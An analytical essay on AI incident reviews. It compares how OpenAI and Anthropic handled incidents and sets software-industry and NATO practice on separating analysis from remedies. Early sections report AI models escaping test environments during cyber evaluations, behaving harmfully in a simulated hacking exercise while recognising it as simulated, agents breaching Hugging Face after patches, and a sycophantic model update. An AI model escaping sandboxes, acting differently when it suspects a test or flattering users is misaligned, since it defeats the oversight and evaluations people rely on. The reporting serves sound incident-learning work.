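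Anthropic found no single root cause in its training for the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that had probably contributed, which allowed it to test a remedy. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), against 4 for the released Mythos 5.

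OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o. Both companies chose a version that people liked despite a faint warning about its behaviour. OpenAI responded with a rule that such warnings can block a launch. Anthropic says it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, but doesn't say how strong a warning would have to be to stop a release.

The security remedies hardly depended on any of this. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and that holds whatever the models believed. The later analysis mattered for training, prompts and monitors that read a model's reasoning, because their success depends on how the model thinks. In this case at least, it made sense to seal the environments at once and study the models further before deciding on the other remedies.

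The July search was also incomplete because it missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest incident then known, from April. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

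### Comparing the three reviews

The table sets out what each company reported. "Not stated" means that its published accounts don't give the information.

| | OpenAI: GPT-4o update | Anthropic: three faults | Anthropic: evaluation incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fix | 27 April 2025 (system prompt); rollback began 28 April | 2 September 2025 (first fix with a date) | 23 July 2026 (evaluations stopped); lasting changes by 31 August |
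| Cause stated | 29 April in brief; 2 May in detail | 12 September (identified); 17 September (explained) | 30 July; revised 31 August and early September |
| Remedies matched to findings | Closely for the release decision, loosely for training | Mostly | Mostly |
| Owner of each remedy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deadline for unfinished remedies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
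| Validation | Not stated | No continuing problems seen by 12 September; no results for longer-term changes | Monitors tested on the original transcripts; newer models tested in simulations |
| Outside check of the account | Not stated | Not stated | METR review agreed; Irregular took part in the first review |

The missing owners and deadlines make unfinished remedies as hard to track from outside as those in OpenAI's August 2026 plan.

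Anthropic reports the most validation for the 2026 incidents, but it tested its monitors on incidents it had already studied, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's simulations provide slightly stronger evidence. In a recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These models often correctly concluded that the exercise was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could differ. The improvement also can't be credited to the incident review, because Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the investigation and attributes the decline to separate changes in training.

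The outside checks are limited. Irregular knew the test environments well, but it was hardly a neutral reviewer because it had built them and shared responsibility for the misunderstanding. METR is better placed, with an agreement with Anthropic that covers all four incidents, runs for an initial eight weeks, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

### What the public accounts leave out

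We can't tell from publication dates the order in which people worked. OpenAI's staff may have discussed new launch rules on the Monday of the rollback, or only after someone had reconstructed the release decision. Neither company describes its review meetings, so we also can't tell whether anyone kept talk of fixes out of the analysis. The published accounts contain little about remedies that staff proposed and managers rejected. Anthropic mentions that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but doesn't say whether they disagreed about what to change.

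A close match between findings and remedies may be partly a result of editing. A public report can omit a finding that has no remedy, or present work already under way as a response. Readers can also mistake earlier work for a response even when the report doesn't present it that way. In its coverage of the August changes, ITPro reported that Anthropic was moving 150 product engineers to security work. But Anthropic says the move was part of an effort that began in April, before it knew of any of the incidents, and that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

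Companies also choose which incidents to write about. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a tagged public response from a developer, deployer or other party involved. That figure is probably too low, because editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and the database relies mainly on press reports. But even a direct acknowledgement counts as a response, so full reviews are rarer still. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. Detailed reviews like the three compared here are therefore a poor guide to how developers handle incidents they never write up.

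## The case for finishing the analysis before discussing remedies

Engineers at ordinary software companies have written at length about how they run their review meetings, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not. Some of these engineers want reviewers to work out how an incident happened before anyone discusses how to fix it. They base their arguments on years of running such meetings, with almost no measurements.

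### Etsy's rule and the people who adopted it

The best-known version of the rule comes from Etsy, an online marketplace. In *Debriefing Facilitation Guide*, Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016) told the people who lead Etsy's reviews that the goal "is not to produce recommendations or remediation items". The goal was for participants to learn how their colleagues normally work, because the people involved in an incident were doing normal work on a normal day.

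In a post introducing the guide, Etsy (2016) gave an example adapted from the notes of a real review. An engineer had caused a nine-minute outage by releasing code that failed eight automatic tests. He told the meeting that he hadn't been paying attention, and his colleagues were ready to write down "engineer error" and move on. The facilitator asked him to retrace his steps on the same screens. The results page showed eight failures, but the 8 looked like a zero because the type was small and italic and its zeros had slashes through them. Most people in the room had misread it too.

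If the meeting had settled on "engineer error", the page would have kept misleading people. The facilitator's questions prevented this. A ban on discussing fixes played no part, since the leader of the testing team suggested changing the page as soon as the problem was discovered.

Under Etsy's rule, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes of a 60-minute meeting reconstructing the timeline, and anyone who thinks of a fix writes it down for later. The group then brainstorms improvements without turning any of them into tasks. About two working days later, a few people who know the systems meet to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

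Other advocates separate analysis from remedies more strictly. Microsoft's online training unit *Helpful practices for learning from failure* moves discussion of repairs from the review to a separate meeting, perhaps with fewer people. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, argues for the same split in *Why I don't like discussing action items during incident reviews*, a 2024 essay on his blog Surfing Complexity. At a conference, Gallego (2018) offered a definition of a review that deliberately omits fixes. The most detailed procedure is the Howie ("how we got here") guide, which Maguire and colleagues published in 2021 with the company Jeli.

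These writers agree partly because they know one another's work. Maguire and colleagues thank Allspaw and Hochstein for their feedback, Hochstein recommends the Etsy guide, and Microsoft links to it. Gallego helped with both guides. Allspaw also has a commercial interest, since his consultancy, Adaptive Capacity Labs, offers clients "Learning, Not Just Fixing", according to its *Company Profile*. They may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion independently.

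### The Howie process, applied to a model update

Suppose the retailer with the refund chatbot moves it to a newer version of the underlying model on a Tuesday. By Thursday, customers are complaining that the chatbot now loses track of what they told it earlier and quotes delivery times for the wrong country. The duty engineer contains the problem by switching back to the old version. A colleague already wants to add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to reread the conversation before each answer, so that the company could return to the new model on Friday. Under the Howie process, his suggestion has to wait until the analysis is finished.

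The first step is to assign an investigator. Maguire and colleagues want somebody who knows the system's basic components, has some training in interviewing and has time to finish the investigation. The investigator should not have taken part in the incident response and should have no authority over the interviewees. The retailer picks an engineer from the payments team.

She collects the data, including staff messages, customers' complaints, the conversations themselves and the test results from before the switch. She also notes each person's team and how long they have worked there. As she reads, she tags the messages that belong in the story and those that raise a question for somebody. Then she draws up timelines from different points of view. The engineers had a quiet Wednesday because their dashboards showed no errors, while the support staff received twice the usual number of complaints.

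Interviews come next, and each should last 20 to 60 minutes. The interviewer explains at the start that the conversation isn't about corrective actions, and the interviewee should talk about five times as much as the interviewer. The engineer who approved the update says the new model had scored higher than the old one on the company's tests. A support agent mentions that the trouble usually starts several messages into a conversation.

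The investigator puts her provisional findings into a "calibration document" and sends it to the participants so they can correct it before they meet. The employee who maintains the tests comments that each test consists of a single question.

At the learning review, the investigator asks everyone to avoid counterfactuals, meaning talk of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, and says corrective actions will go into a "parking lot", a list for later. PagerDuty still gives facilitators almost the same script in *Meet*, its current version of this step. The group goes through the story, hears from people who know each part of the system, and discusses between two and five themes. When the colleague brings up his new instruction, the investigator thanks him, makes a note and moves on. Somebody then recalls that the company wrote its tests when the chatbot could answer only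 one question at a time. Nobody had revisited them after it began holding conversations.

The report covers that story, including the history of the tests, and goes to people across the company. The last step is an action items meeting of the teams that will do the work and the managers who set their priorities. They decide to add long conversations to the tests, then use the improved tests to find out whether the colleague's instruction works.

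His instruction alone might have ended the complaints. But the retailer's existing tests couldn't have checked it on long conversations, and the next model update would have gone through the same inadequate tests. OpenAI also responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update with a new prompt first, and only later turned to the missing test. Still, the invented case makes the method look better than it should, because someone discussing the new instruction could have asked how to test it and found the same gap on Thursday afternoon.

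Maguire and colleagues recommend the full process only for incidents that people are likely to learn from, such as a near disaster, an apparent repeat, or an incident that involved more than two teams. They concede that many organisations "struggle to hold even just one meeting", and suggest that those organisations discuss action items in the last part of the review.

### People propose fixes before they understand the problem

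The most common argument for waiting is that people in reviews want solutions "often before the problem is fully understood", as PagerDuty's *Post-incident reviews* puts it. Its example is two imaginary services, Gandalf and Atlas. A new customer feature in Gandalf sends more traffic to Atlas and exposes a years-old bug there. The Atlas team adds capacity without knowing much about the change. Afterwards, a reviewer could propose fixing the bug, adding a test or an alert, scaling Atlas automatically, or requiring the Gandalf team to announce its changes. The right choice depends on whether the company wants to prevent this exact failure or help the two teams work together when something else breaks, and reviewers who start with the bug may never discuss that question.

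Allspaw and colleagues make the stronger claim that, more often than not, early suggestions turn out to be pointless once the group has been through the whole timeline. They offer this as Etsy's experience and give no count. Participants in Etsy's reviews write down their early ideas, so the claim would be easy to check by comparing those notes with the remedies the company eventually chose.

Keeping a fix out of the conversation probably doesn't keep it from steering the analysis, though the argument assumes it does. An engineer who arrives convinced that the chatbot needs a better prompt can keep quiet about it and still ask only about prompts. Etsy acknowledged a similar problem when it observed that teams often come to a review with their story already settled.

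Etsy responded by training facilitators to draw out other accounts. Its internal course had three seminars, a workshop, and a period in which new facilitators shadowed others and received feedback. If reviews at Etsy did improve, the skilled questioning may have helped more than the rule about fixes, and a company that copied only the rule might see less improvement than it hoped for.

### Talk of fixes uses up the meeting

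Hochstein argues that discussing fixes in an incident review takes time away from learning how the system behaved. Nobody in a large company understands the whole system, he says, and every incident involves something important that somebody didn't know. The review may be the only meeting where people from many teams look closely at the system's behavior. He adds that the details of a fix tend to interest only a few of those present, though he calls this a "very subjective observation".

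He adds, "A learning meeting will never happen later, but action items discussion will." Teams already want to prevent a repeat, and they will have to discuss the work anyway when they plan the next quarter. He says he has often heard teams in reviews list fixes they had already finished, and never learned anything from it. He bases this on meetings he has attended, and describes his view as a minority one.

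Hochstein is plainly right that a fixed hour forces a choice between analyzing the incident and discussing fixes. His argument also assumes that people learn less about the system from discussing fixes than from analyzing the incident. *Why I like discussing actions items in incident reviews*, a reply from the company incident.io, disputes that assumption.

The later discussion is less certain to happen. Maguire and colleagues found that many organisations can barely hold one meeting, so a second could be dropped, whatever its subject. As a safeguard, Rantil suggests that reviewers record "action item candidates" and take them to the team's normal planning session, where the people who must agree to the work are present. He believes, from his own career, that deciding without those people is the main reason remedies get lost.

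The best evidence on this point comes from the company that J. Paul Reed observed for *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*. The company used its reviews mostly to share context, such as what teams had believed about the system and what pressures they were under. It could do so because teams were expected to arrive with their own lists of fixes, some already complete. Teams could also decide against a fix and accept occasional short outages if other work mattered more.

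This supports Hochstein's view of how to use the meeting, but it doesn't support finishing the analysis before choosing remedies, because the teams chose many of their remedies before the review began. Reed also didn't compare the company with one that spent its reviews on fixes, so his study can't show which approach leads to fewer incidents.

### Looking for something fixable narrows the search

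People may also overlook other causes once they find one that suggests a repair. Etsy warned that naming a root cause is "seductive" because it lets a group feel that it has understood the event and can move on. In an example from Microsoft's training unit, an engineer who is asked why a system stopped working may answer that the disk filled up. That suggests an obvious repair, and nobody goes on to ask how staff noticed the full disk or what they checked first. The unit therefore recommends asking "how" and "what" instead of "why".

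People also tend to look for causes that suit the remedies they know how to provide. Allspaw and colleagues point out that software engineers who want to make something safer will usually write or change software. They describe a "dashboard trap", in which a review ends by adding one more graph to the many staff already have to check. Each addition makes the important signals harder to spot. In the retailer's case, rewriting the prompt is similarly appealing because anyone on the team can do it in five minutes.

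Managers can add to the pressure. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Some Observations On the Messy Realities of Incident Reviews* (2019) claims that a manager who complains about too few action items really wants to reduce the incident to a "manageable discrete list". In *Findings From The Field*, Allspaw reported after two years of studying incidents that companies across the industry gave learning low priority and, as a result, had "a narrow focus on fixing". These are a consultant's observations, and his firm is paid to correct the problem he describes. But they fit the survey that Reed cites, in which nearly all respondents saw recording remedies as the main purpose of a review.

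However, moving the discussion of fixes to another day won't remove pressure that comes from management. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) argues that when a company sets a target for completing action items, people write easy ones. PagerDuty similarly says that blanket deadlines lead teams to choose tasks small enough to finish in time. An engineer who expects such a target when fixes are discussed has a reason to prefer simple causes during the analysis. To get the full benefit of a separate meeting, the company would also have to change how it judges the results.

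An organisation can at least be open about what the meeting is for. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes a facilitator there who used to talk about learning but still concentrated on finding action items. After a session with Allspaw, the facilitator decided that participants would learn more if producing action items became an explicit "non-goal". This is one adopter's judgement, but it suggests that encouraging people to learn may not change a meeting much while everyone still expects it to end with a list of action items.

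### A short delay improves the choice of remedy

The last argument is that waiting produces better remedies. Allspaw and colleagues want people to have "soak time", a couple of days for ideas from the review to settle before anyone commits to them. They expect this to produce better tasks than a group would come up with in the last few minutes of the review. Microsoft recommends waiting a day or two for the same reason, and predicts that people will then find the repairs that achieve the most for the least effort.

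The published support for this is thin. Allspaw and colleagues call it "a well-documented phenomenon" that solutions come to people suddenly during unrelated activities, but their source is a Business Insider article about people having their best ideas in the shower. Microsoft appeals to the subconscious without citing a source. Maguire and colleagues write that "research has shown" that action items from review meetings are rushed and that many are later dismissed, completed without benefit or left undone, but they name no study. Researchers have examined how investigators choose remedies, but none of these writers uses that work on this point.

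Etsy's measures of success also wouldn't show whether finishing the analysis first leads to better remedies. Allspaw and colleagues count a review as successful if at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would attend another. A review could meet both criteria and still lead to a useless remedy.

Even so, the advice is sensible when waiting does little harm. The retailer has gone back to its old model, so it loses very little by spending two more days on the analysis. If the supplier had already withdrawn the old model, customers would get bad answers throughout the delay. The team would then do better to add the colleague's instruction at once, as containment, and decide later whether to keep it.

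The wait is also longer than "a day or two", because that period begins only after the review meeting. Before the meeting, an investigator who follows the Howie process has to read the messages, interview people and circulate a draft. For a complicated incident that could take weeks, and the containment has to hold throughout.

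## The case for discussing remedies during the review

Engineers who discuss remedies during the review want to avoid delay, but they also think people learn how a system works partly by arguing over how to change it. If a meeting forbids such arguments, they expect the participants to understand the incident less well. Chris Evans, a co-founder of incident.io, makes this case in *Why I like discussing actions items in incident reviews*, his reply to Hochstein. His company sells incident-management software, so he has a commercial interest too. Google's engineers have long discussed remedies in their reviews, though they defend the practice at less length.

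### How Google and incident.io combine the two jobs

Google calls its written record of an incident a postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives three goals for a postmortem: to document the incident, understand its root causes and, "especially", put effective preventive actions in place. Senior engineers check the depth of each draft's analysis and the quality of its action plan in the same review. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes a typical review meeting, which covers the timeline and causes, then the lessons, then the action items.

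Lunney and colleagues see no need for a break between the root-cause analysis and the action plan, but they want the analysis to determine the plan and warn that a shallow analysis leads to superficial fixes. They also require at least one high-priority action item after any incident that users could see. A later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, calls a postmortem with no action items "ineffective".

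Evans is less strict about results and thinks a review can succeed without producing any action items. He has people suggest improvements as they go through the incident, rather than in a separate part of the meeting, and the facilitator stops them from planning every detail.

### Proposing a fix can expose a gap

In one of Evans's examples, an engineer finds that a runbook (written instructions for operating a system) lacks a step, and suggests adding it. A colleague asks whether people should be following that runbook without understanding each step. In another, the fault affects only the company's version of a database, so somebody proposes an upgrade, which raises the question of why the company is running such an old version. Both questions are about how people normally work, which Etsy's facilitators also try to uncover.

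The retailer's refund incident shows why proposing a remedy might reveal something that a timeline doesn't. Suppose someone at the review suggests adding a date check to the refund tool. To specify the check, the engineers have to decide how it will treat the holiday extension for gifts, and they discover that the tool has no record of which orders were gifts. Even a chatbot that had read the full policy would have had to take the customer's word that an order was a gift. This gap might never have appeared in the timeline, because nothing in the system tried to verify a gift that weekend.

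Hochstein, writing on Surfing Complexity, objects that discussing fixes shifts people from examining how the system behaved to speculating about how it might behave. In this example, though, the speculation uncovers a fact about the existing system.

Evans's examples are illustrations, and each depends on somebody asking the second question. If everyone agrees to update the runbook and moves on, the company learns little else from the incident. *Incident reviews*, incident.io's guide to running these meetings, therefore makes its advice conditional on good facilitation. Etsy's method also depends on good facilitation, so either approach may disappoint a company with poor facilitators.

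### Catching side effects depends on who attends

Evans also thinks a group is more likely to notice when a remedy would break something else. He imagines a platform team announcing a database upgrade and the application team replying that an old program depends on the current version. If the platform team had decided alone, the upgrade might have caused the next incident. Lunney and colleagues similarly warn against throwing work "over the wall" to another team without discussing it first.

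Getting the right people to attend the review is difficult. Evans wants to limit attendance to those involved in the incident, relevant experts and stakeholders, because people speak less openly in front of an audience. But the team that owns the old program may have had nothing to do with the incident, in which case nobody would think to invite it. Inviting every team that a remedy might affect would create the large audience Evans wants to avoid. Google partly solves this problem by involving partner teams in drafting the postmortem, where they can object in writing.

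A discussion can also catch only the side effects that someone present can foresee. Anthropic's engineers didn't know that the workaround they removed in August 2025 was hiding a second fault, so discussing the change in a review would probably not have helped.

### Whether decisions lose momentum

Some engineers fear that people will lose interest in a remedy if they don't discuss it straight away. Riskified's *The Postmortem Meeting* recommends discussing action items in the meeting partly because this "helps ensure that those tasks will be completed". This claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

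In *Why post-mortem action items die*, incident.io agrees that people move on after a review but attributes abandoned remedies to vague wording, the lack of a named owner, lists kept outside the team's usual planning tool, and nobody checking on progress. A remedy agreed during the review can have any of these problems. Google's reviews cover action items, yet Lunney and colleagues call poor follow-up the most common shortcoming in the thousands of postmortems Google has conducted. Among unfinished items, those in the second-highest of four priority levels had been open almost as long as those in the lowest.

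*Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?* gives a rough idea of how much a delay would matter. In incident.io's data on 14,000 follow-up tasks, the median task took seven days to complete. The fastest quarter took less than a day, and the slowest quarter took about three weeks or more. Two days of reflection would be a long wait for a quick repair but would matter little for a three-week project. The company doesn't report how many tasks were never finished, or compare customers who discuss fixes in the review with those who wait.

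Google has a better argument for prompt analysis. It praises a postmortem that engineers circulated within a week, because the people involved still remembered the details and those affected were waiting for an explanation. But a team could analyse the incident on Tuesday, choose remedies on Thursday, and still circulate the postmortem within a week.

### Using a remedy to test a cause

Lunney and colleagues class a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a system, as mitigation, but a rollback can also provide evidence about the cause. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service. He rolled it back immediately, and the outage lasted four minutes. The recovery was good evidence that the release was responsible, even before anyone could explain how.

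If a change caused a failure and is still causing it, undoing the change should end the failure. If the failure continues, the team needs to look for another cause, or for damage that the rollback didn't undo. If the failure ends and then returns when engineers reapply the change in a test environment, that is stronger evidence that the change caused it. Requiring a complete analysis before trying any remedy would rule out one of the quickest ways to improve the analysis.

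Trying a remedy can be a good way to test a theory about what caused an AI incident. After the retailer's model update, the duty engineer restored the old model and changed nothing else. If the complaints about forgotten messages stop, the update was very probably responsible. The colleague who wanted to tell the chatbot to reread each conversation thought the new model was receiving the earlier messages but not using them. The team could test this by running the new model on the same long conversations with and without his instruction. If the instruction made no difference, the team should check whether the earlier messages were reaching the model at all.

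The comparison is much less informative when several things change at once. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the old model, so either step could have made ChatGPT less sycophantic that Monday. Even rolling back the model alone could only have pointed to the update as a whole, and the training changes in it may have interacted. Four changes can be combined in 16 ways, and each combination might need its own training run.

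When several faults overlap, a symptom that only one of them causes can help show whether the fix for that fault worked. Anthropic's engineers, who had three overlapping faults to fix, could check the misconfiguration fix by looking for stray Thai and Chinese characters in English answers. A general fall in complaints would not have shown which fixes had worked.

Rare failures make testing slower, because a model can answer correctly many times before it fails. Suppose the chatbot makes a particular mistake in 1% of conversations, independently of one another, and the team tries a remedy that does nothing. The next 100 conversations still have a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. The team would need about 300 clean conversations to bring the chance of being fooled down to 5%. Testing a fix may take days, even if the fix takes only five minutes to write.

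Some trials are also too dangerous to run on a live system. In an example from Google, an automated process for retiring a rack of servers failed partway through, and engineers ran it again to find out why. By then the list of servers to retire was empty. A bug made the software treat the empty list as covering every server of that type, and within minutes it had erased their disks worldwide. Few users noticed, but the engineers couldn't undo the test, and reinstalling the servers took two days.

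OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 was, in effect, a test of whether its patches would hold, and Hugging Face suffered some of the harm when they didn't. A week without incident after the restart would have proved little, because the agents could still have been looking for another way out. Patches for ordinary bugs don't have this problem. When a system can search for ways around a remedy, engineers need to test the remedy in an environment where failure would be harmless.

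### Chapman's three functions

Brent Chapman takes a position between the two camps. He founded the consultancy Great Circle Associates, and his profile in *Free Tech Talks on Incident Management* credits him with creating Google's incident-management system and helping to refine its postmortem process. He has come to favour more separation than Google's guidance calls for. The usual one-hour review, he writes, is really "three meetings in a trench coat":

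- a working meeting, in which the responders piece together what happened and test their explanations
- an action items meeting, in which people name the problems that need attention
- a presentation, which passes the findings on to people who weren't involved.

Each of the three meetings has its own ideal list of participants, so a combined meeting either leaves some people out or makes others sit through parts they don't need. Chapman thinks the working meeting matters most because the other two depend on it. It is also the most likely to suffer when they are combined, because deciding what to do feels more urgent than working out what happened.

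He calls the distinction "a diagnostic tool" and doesn't recommend three meetings for every incident. Even companies with the most mature practices, he says, hold one meeting for most incidents. He suggests that a company consider splitting the meeting if its reviews feel rushed or action items dominate them. Severity is a poor guide, since a small incident can take longer to understand than a large one. In a combined meeting, he would leave action items until the last 15 minutes or, if possible, wait another 24 hours. In his experience, teams that wait produce fewer and better action items, though, like Etsy, he offers no figures.

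Chapman also limits his action items meeting to identifying problems, without proposing solutions, because the people best able to design a fix may be absent. The retailer would record that its refund tool accepts orders of any age, and let the engineers who maintain the tool choose between a date check and some other control. This should keep the group from settling on a poor design, but it would also lose some of the benefit Evans describes, because the missing record of gifts was discovered only when someone tried to specify the date check.

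### What the two sides still disagree about

Hochstein and Evans partly have different meetings in mind. Hochstein describes reviews that are often open to any interested employee, where the details of a fix will bore most of the audience. Evans prefers a small group and concedes that Hochstein has a point about larger incidents. In Chapman's terms, Evans is mostly describing a working meeting, while Hochstein also wants the review to serve as the presentation.

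Neither side objects to containment or small repairs before the review. Evans says that a team that has already made the right changes shouldn't invent more, and he doesn't want people to commit to major work on the spot. *Incident reviews* recommends Etsy's "soak time" before teams commit to remedies. Rantil welcomes ideas for remedies in the review but doesn't want decisions made there. The Howie process comes close to this. According to PagerDuty's *Appendices*, participants can pool their ideas in writing a day or two after the meeting.

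Evans and Hochstein still disagree about what to do when somebody suggests a lasting remedy before the group fully understands the incident. Evans would spend a few minutes asking why the remedy might help and what it might break, while Hochstein would return to discussing what happened. Hochstein thinks that learning more about a system improves the action items, but that "the reverse isn't true". Evans thinks that working on action items also helps the group learn about the system.

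Researchers could test this by recording reviews and noting whether the discussion after each suggestion produces new facts about the system or only details of the fix. Neither man offers such data. The answer probably depends on the suggestion. Asking why a database is so old may teach everyone something, while choosing the threshold for a new alert will interest only the people who have to set it.

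## How military lessons processes work and how they differ from commercial ones

Under NATO's written procedure for learning from its operations and exercises, the staff who analyse an event also recommend what to change, starting with the first form they fill in. Someone with the authority to order the change then decides whether to make it. Neither Hochstein nor Evans proposes handling remedies this way.

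*The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022), from the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), sets out NATO's procedure for learning lessons. JALLC leads this work for the alliance and runs the online portal where staff record lessons. The procedure covers problems and successes of any kind, so a headquarters would handle an AI failure the same way as a late fuel delivery.

### From observation to lesson learned

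In a hypothetical example, a NATO headquarters runs a two-week exercise with software that sorts supply requests into urgent and routine. A contractor built the software on a commercial language model. On the fourth day, the software marks a field hospital's request for blood as routine, and supply staff see it nine hours late. Nobody is harmed because soldiers are playing the casualties. The logistics officer on duty contains the problem by having her staff read every medical request themselves.

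The table shows how such an event becomes a lesson learned.

| Step | Who acts | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Anyone on the staff; a lessons learned staff officer reviews it | An observation form in the portal |
| Analysis | The lessons learned staff officer or a colleague in the relevant division, with an expert if necessary | The same form, updated with a root cause, a recommended remedy and a proposed tasking authority |
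| Endorsement | Leaders of the originating authority, usually the headquarters that made the observation | A lesson identified |
| Decision | The tasking authority, which can order the remedy and provide resources | An approved lesson with orders to an action body, or a "noted" lesson with reasons |
| Action plan | The action body, which will do the work | A plan with milestones and any validation requirements, for the tasking authority to approve |
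| Implementation | The action body | Progress reports to the tasking authority |
| Validation | The tasking authority, with an independent expert if time allows | A lesson learned |

The observation form has fields for what happened, why it happened, what should change and who could order the change, so the logistics officer has to commit to a cause and a remedy almost at once. She writes that the software doesn't understand medical requests and that people should sort them from now on.

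The lessons learned staff officer checks that the observation rests on facts, that no existing lesson offers a solution, and that the problem lies in the system and is "not just a simple error made by somebody". Judging that last point before the analysis is risky. Etsy's reviewers were ready to blame an engineer's carelessness until they looked at the page he had misread, and a NATO reviewer with only their first account might have rejected it. NATO JALLC warns against blaming human error when the procedures are ineffective, but a reviewer may need the analysis to tell which is at fault.

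Analysts look for the root cause first and then for a remedy. Here they find that the software sorted similar requests correctly at an exercise in the spring. Since then the model's developer has replaced it with a newer version, and nobody has retested the software. The analysts drop the officer's recommendation and propose running several hundred old requests through the software after every change of model, then comparing the results with decisions by experienced staff.

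The headquarters' leaders endorse this as a lesson identified and send it to the command that manages the logistics software. As the tasking authority, that command can approve the lesson and commit resources, ask for more analysis, or "note" the lesson, which ends the process. It approves the lesson, and its software team writes a plan to have the test ready by March and validate it at the next exercise. If all urgent medical requests get through on time, the lesson identified can become a lesson learned. One good exercise would be modest evidence, though, particularly if the model hadn't changed in between.

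Under NATO's definition, a lesson learned needs validation only "when necessary", which is less strict than NATO's vocabulary suggests. The tasking authority decides how thorough the validation should be, and an expert's opinion is often enough.

Staff may also have to return a lesson to an earlier step, for example when new facts emerge or a remedy doesn't work. In 2022 the person who managed the portal at each headquarters couldn't do this in the portal without JALLC's help.

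### Where NATO draws the line

A NATO "lesson identified" includes a recommended remedy that nobody has yet agreed to carry out, so NATO separates recommending a remedy from deciding to adopt it. Hochstein, Microsoft and the Howie guide favour an earlier separation, with one meeting to understand the incident and another to propose remedies. NATO's form has a space for the logistics officer's suggestion, which a Howie facilitator would put on a list for later.

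NATO tells analysts to establish the cause before they settle on a remedy, but the same people do both, and nothing requires them to pause in between. NATO's process is therefore not a precedent for banning discussion of fixes from a review. Lunney and colleagues describe a similar approach at Google.

Because the tasking authority decides which remedies to adopt, the analysts can recommend one that their own headquarters couldn't pay for, and the authority can refuse it without asking them to change their account of the cause.

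But under NATO's arrangement, analysts have a reason to prefer fixable causes, much like the software engineers whom Allspaw and colleagues describe. On NATO JALLC's checklist, an observation isn't mature until it includes a recommendation that addresses the root cause and names a suitable tasking authority, so a cause that nobody knows how to fix can't become a lesson identified. The checklist partly offsets this incentive by having analysts consider whether any other obvious cause or remedy remains.

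The separation between analysis and remedial action can also weaken. NATO JALLC recommends some coordination with the tasking authority during the analysis, to make sure it will have the resources to act. This avoids recommendations that can't be carried out, but an analyst who learns that there is no money for testing may recommend something less expensive instead. When the originating and tasking authorities are the same headquarters, its leaders can endorse and approve a lesson in a single decision. The analysts still don't make that decision, but no outside body reviews their work before the headquarters acts on it.

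### What NATO expects of an analysis

For larger studies, NATO JALLC's *JALLC Analysis Handbook* (2024) describes the centre's standards for its own analysts. They work through six sets of activities: clarifying the question, designing the analysis, collecting and analysing data, developing findings, drafting the report and improving the draft. To develop findings, they decide which results matter, consider possible causes and effects, look for gaps in their reasoning, and collect more evidence to fill them.

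The activities overlap and repeat. Analysts are supposed to ask whether each recommendation will resolve the issue, and they may have to return to the evidence as a result. In the invented case, they would find a weakness in the proposed test, because old requests can't show whether a new model will understand an abbreviation that units have only just started using. To improve the test, the analysts would have to find out how often the units' vocabulary changes, which they hadn't needed to know before. They would be learning about the system by working on a remedy, as Evans describes.

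The amount of checking depends on the type of study. In the simplest, analysts may report what participants said in a workshop or an after-action review (a discussion held after an exercise) without verifying it. More demanding studies compare early observations with other evidence. In the most complex, analysts collect data specifically for the study and examine cause and effect in depth, perhaps across five years of an operation. A commander reading a JALLC finding therefore needs to know which type of study produced it.

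NATO JALLC accepts that much of the evidence will be subjective. NATO has staff from over 30 nations, who may reasonably disagree about what the problem was. Analysts should treat these accounts methodically and combine them with official records, since the records alone often don't explain a complex problem. Maguire and colleagues similarly tell investigators to draw up timelines from several points of view. JALLC's drafts go through the authors' own review, an analytical review, an editorial review and an external one. These are standards and don't show how often analysts meet them.

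The US armed services share a similar system, the Joint Lessons Learned Program, with phases called discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. These terms can mislead anyone who moves between the two systems. In the US programme, "validation" comes early and means confirming that an observation deserves further work, while "evaluation" is the later check on whether a remedy succeeded. NATO JALLC warns of such differences between lessons processes.

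### Authority and speed

A NATO tasking authority can order an action body to carry out a remedy, whereas a software review often ends with a request to people who don't answer to the reviewers. Those people may decline it, as teams could at the company Reed observed.

However, NATO's lessons policy binds NATO's own bodies but is only a guide for member nations, so the alliance can't use it to order a member's army to change its training. Company executives can act quickly when they consider a problem serious. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began searching them for escapes.

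NATO's more unusual strength may be that it records refusals. A tasking authority that "notes" a lesson, meaning it decides not to act on it, has to explain why, and the explanation goes into the portal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reviews, by contrast, contain little about remedies that managers rejected.

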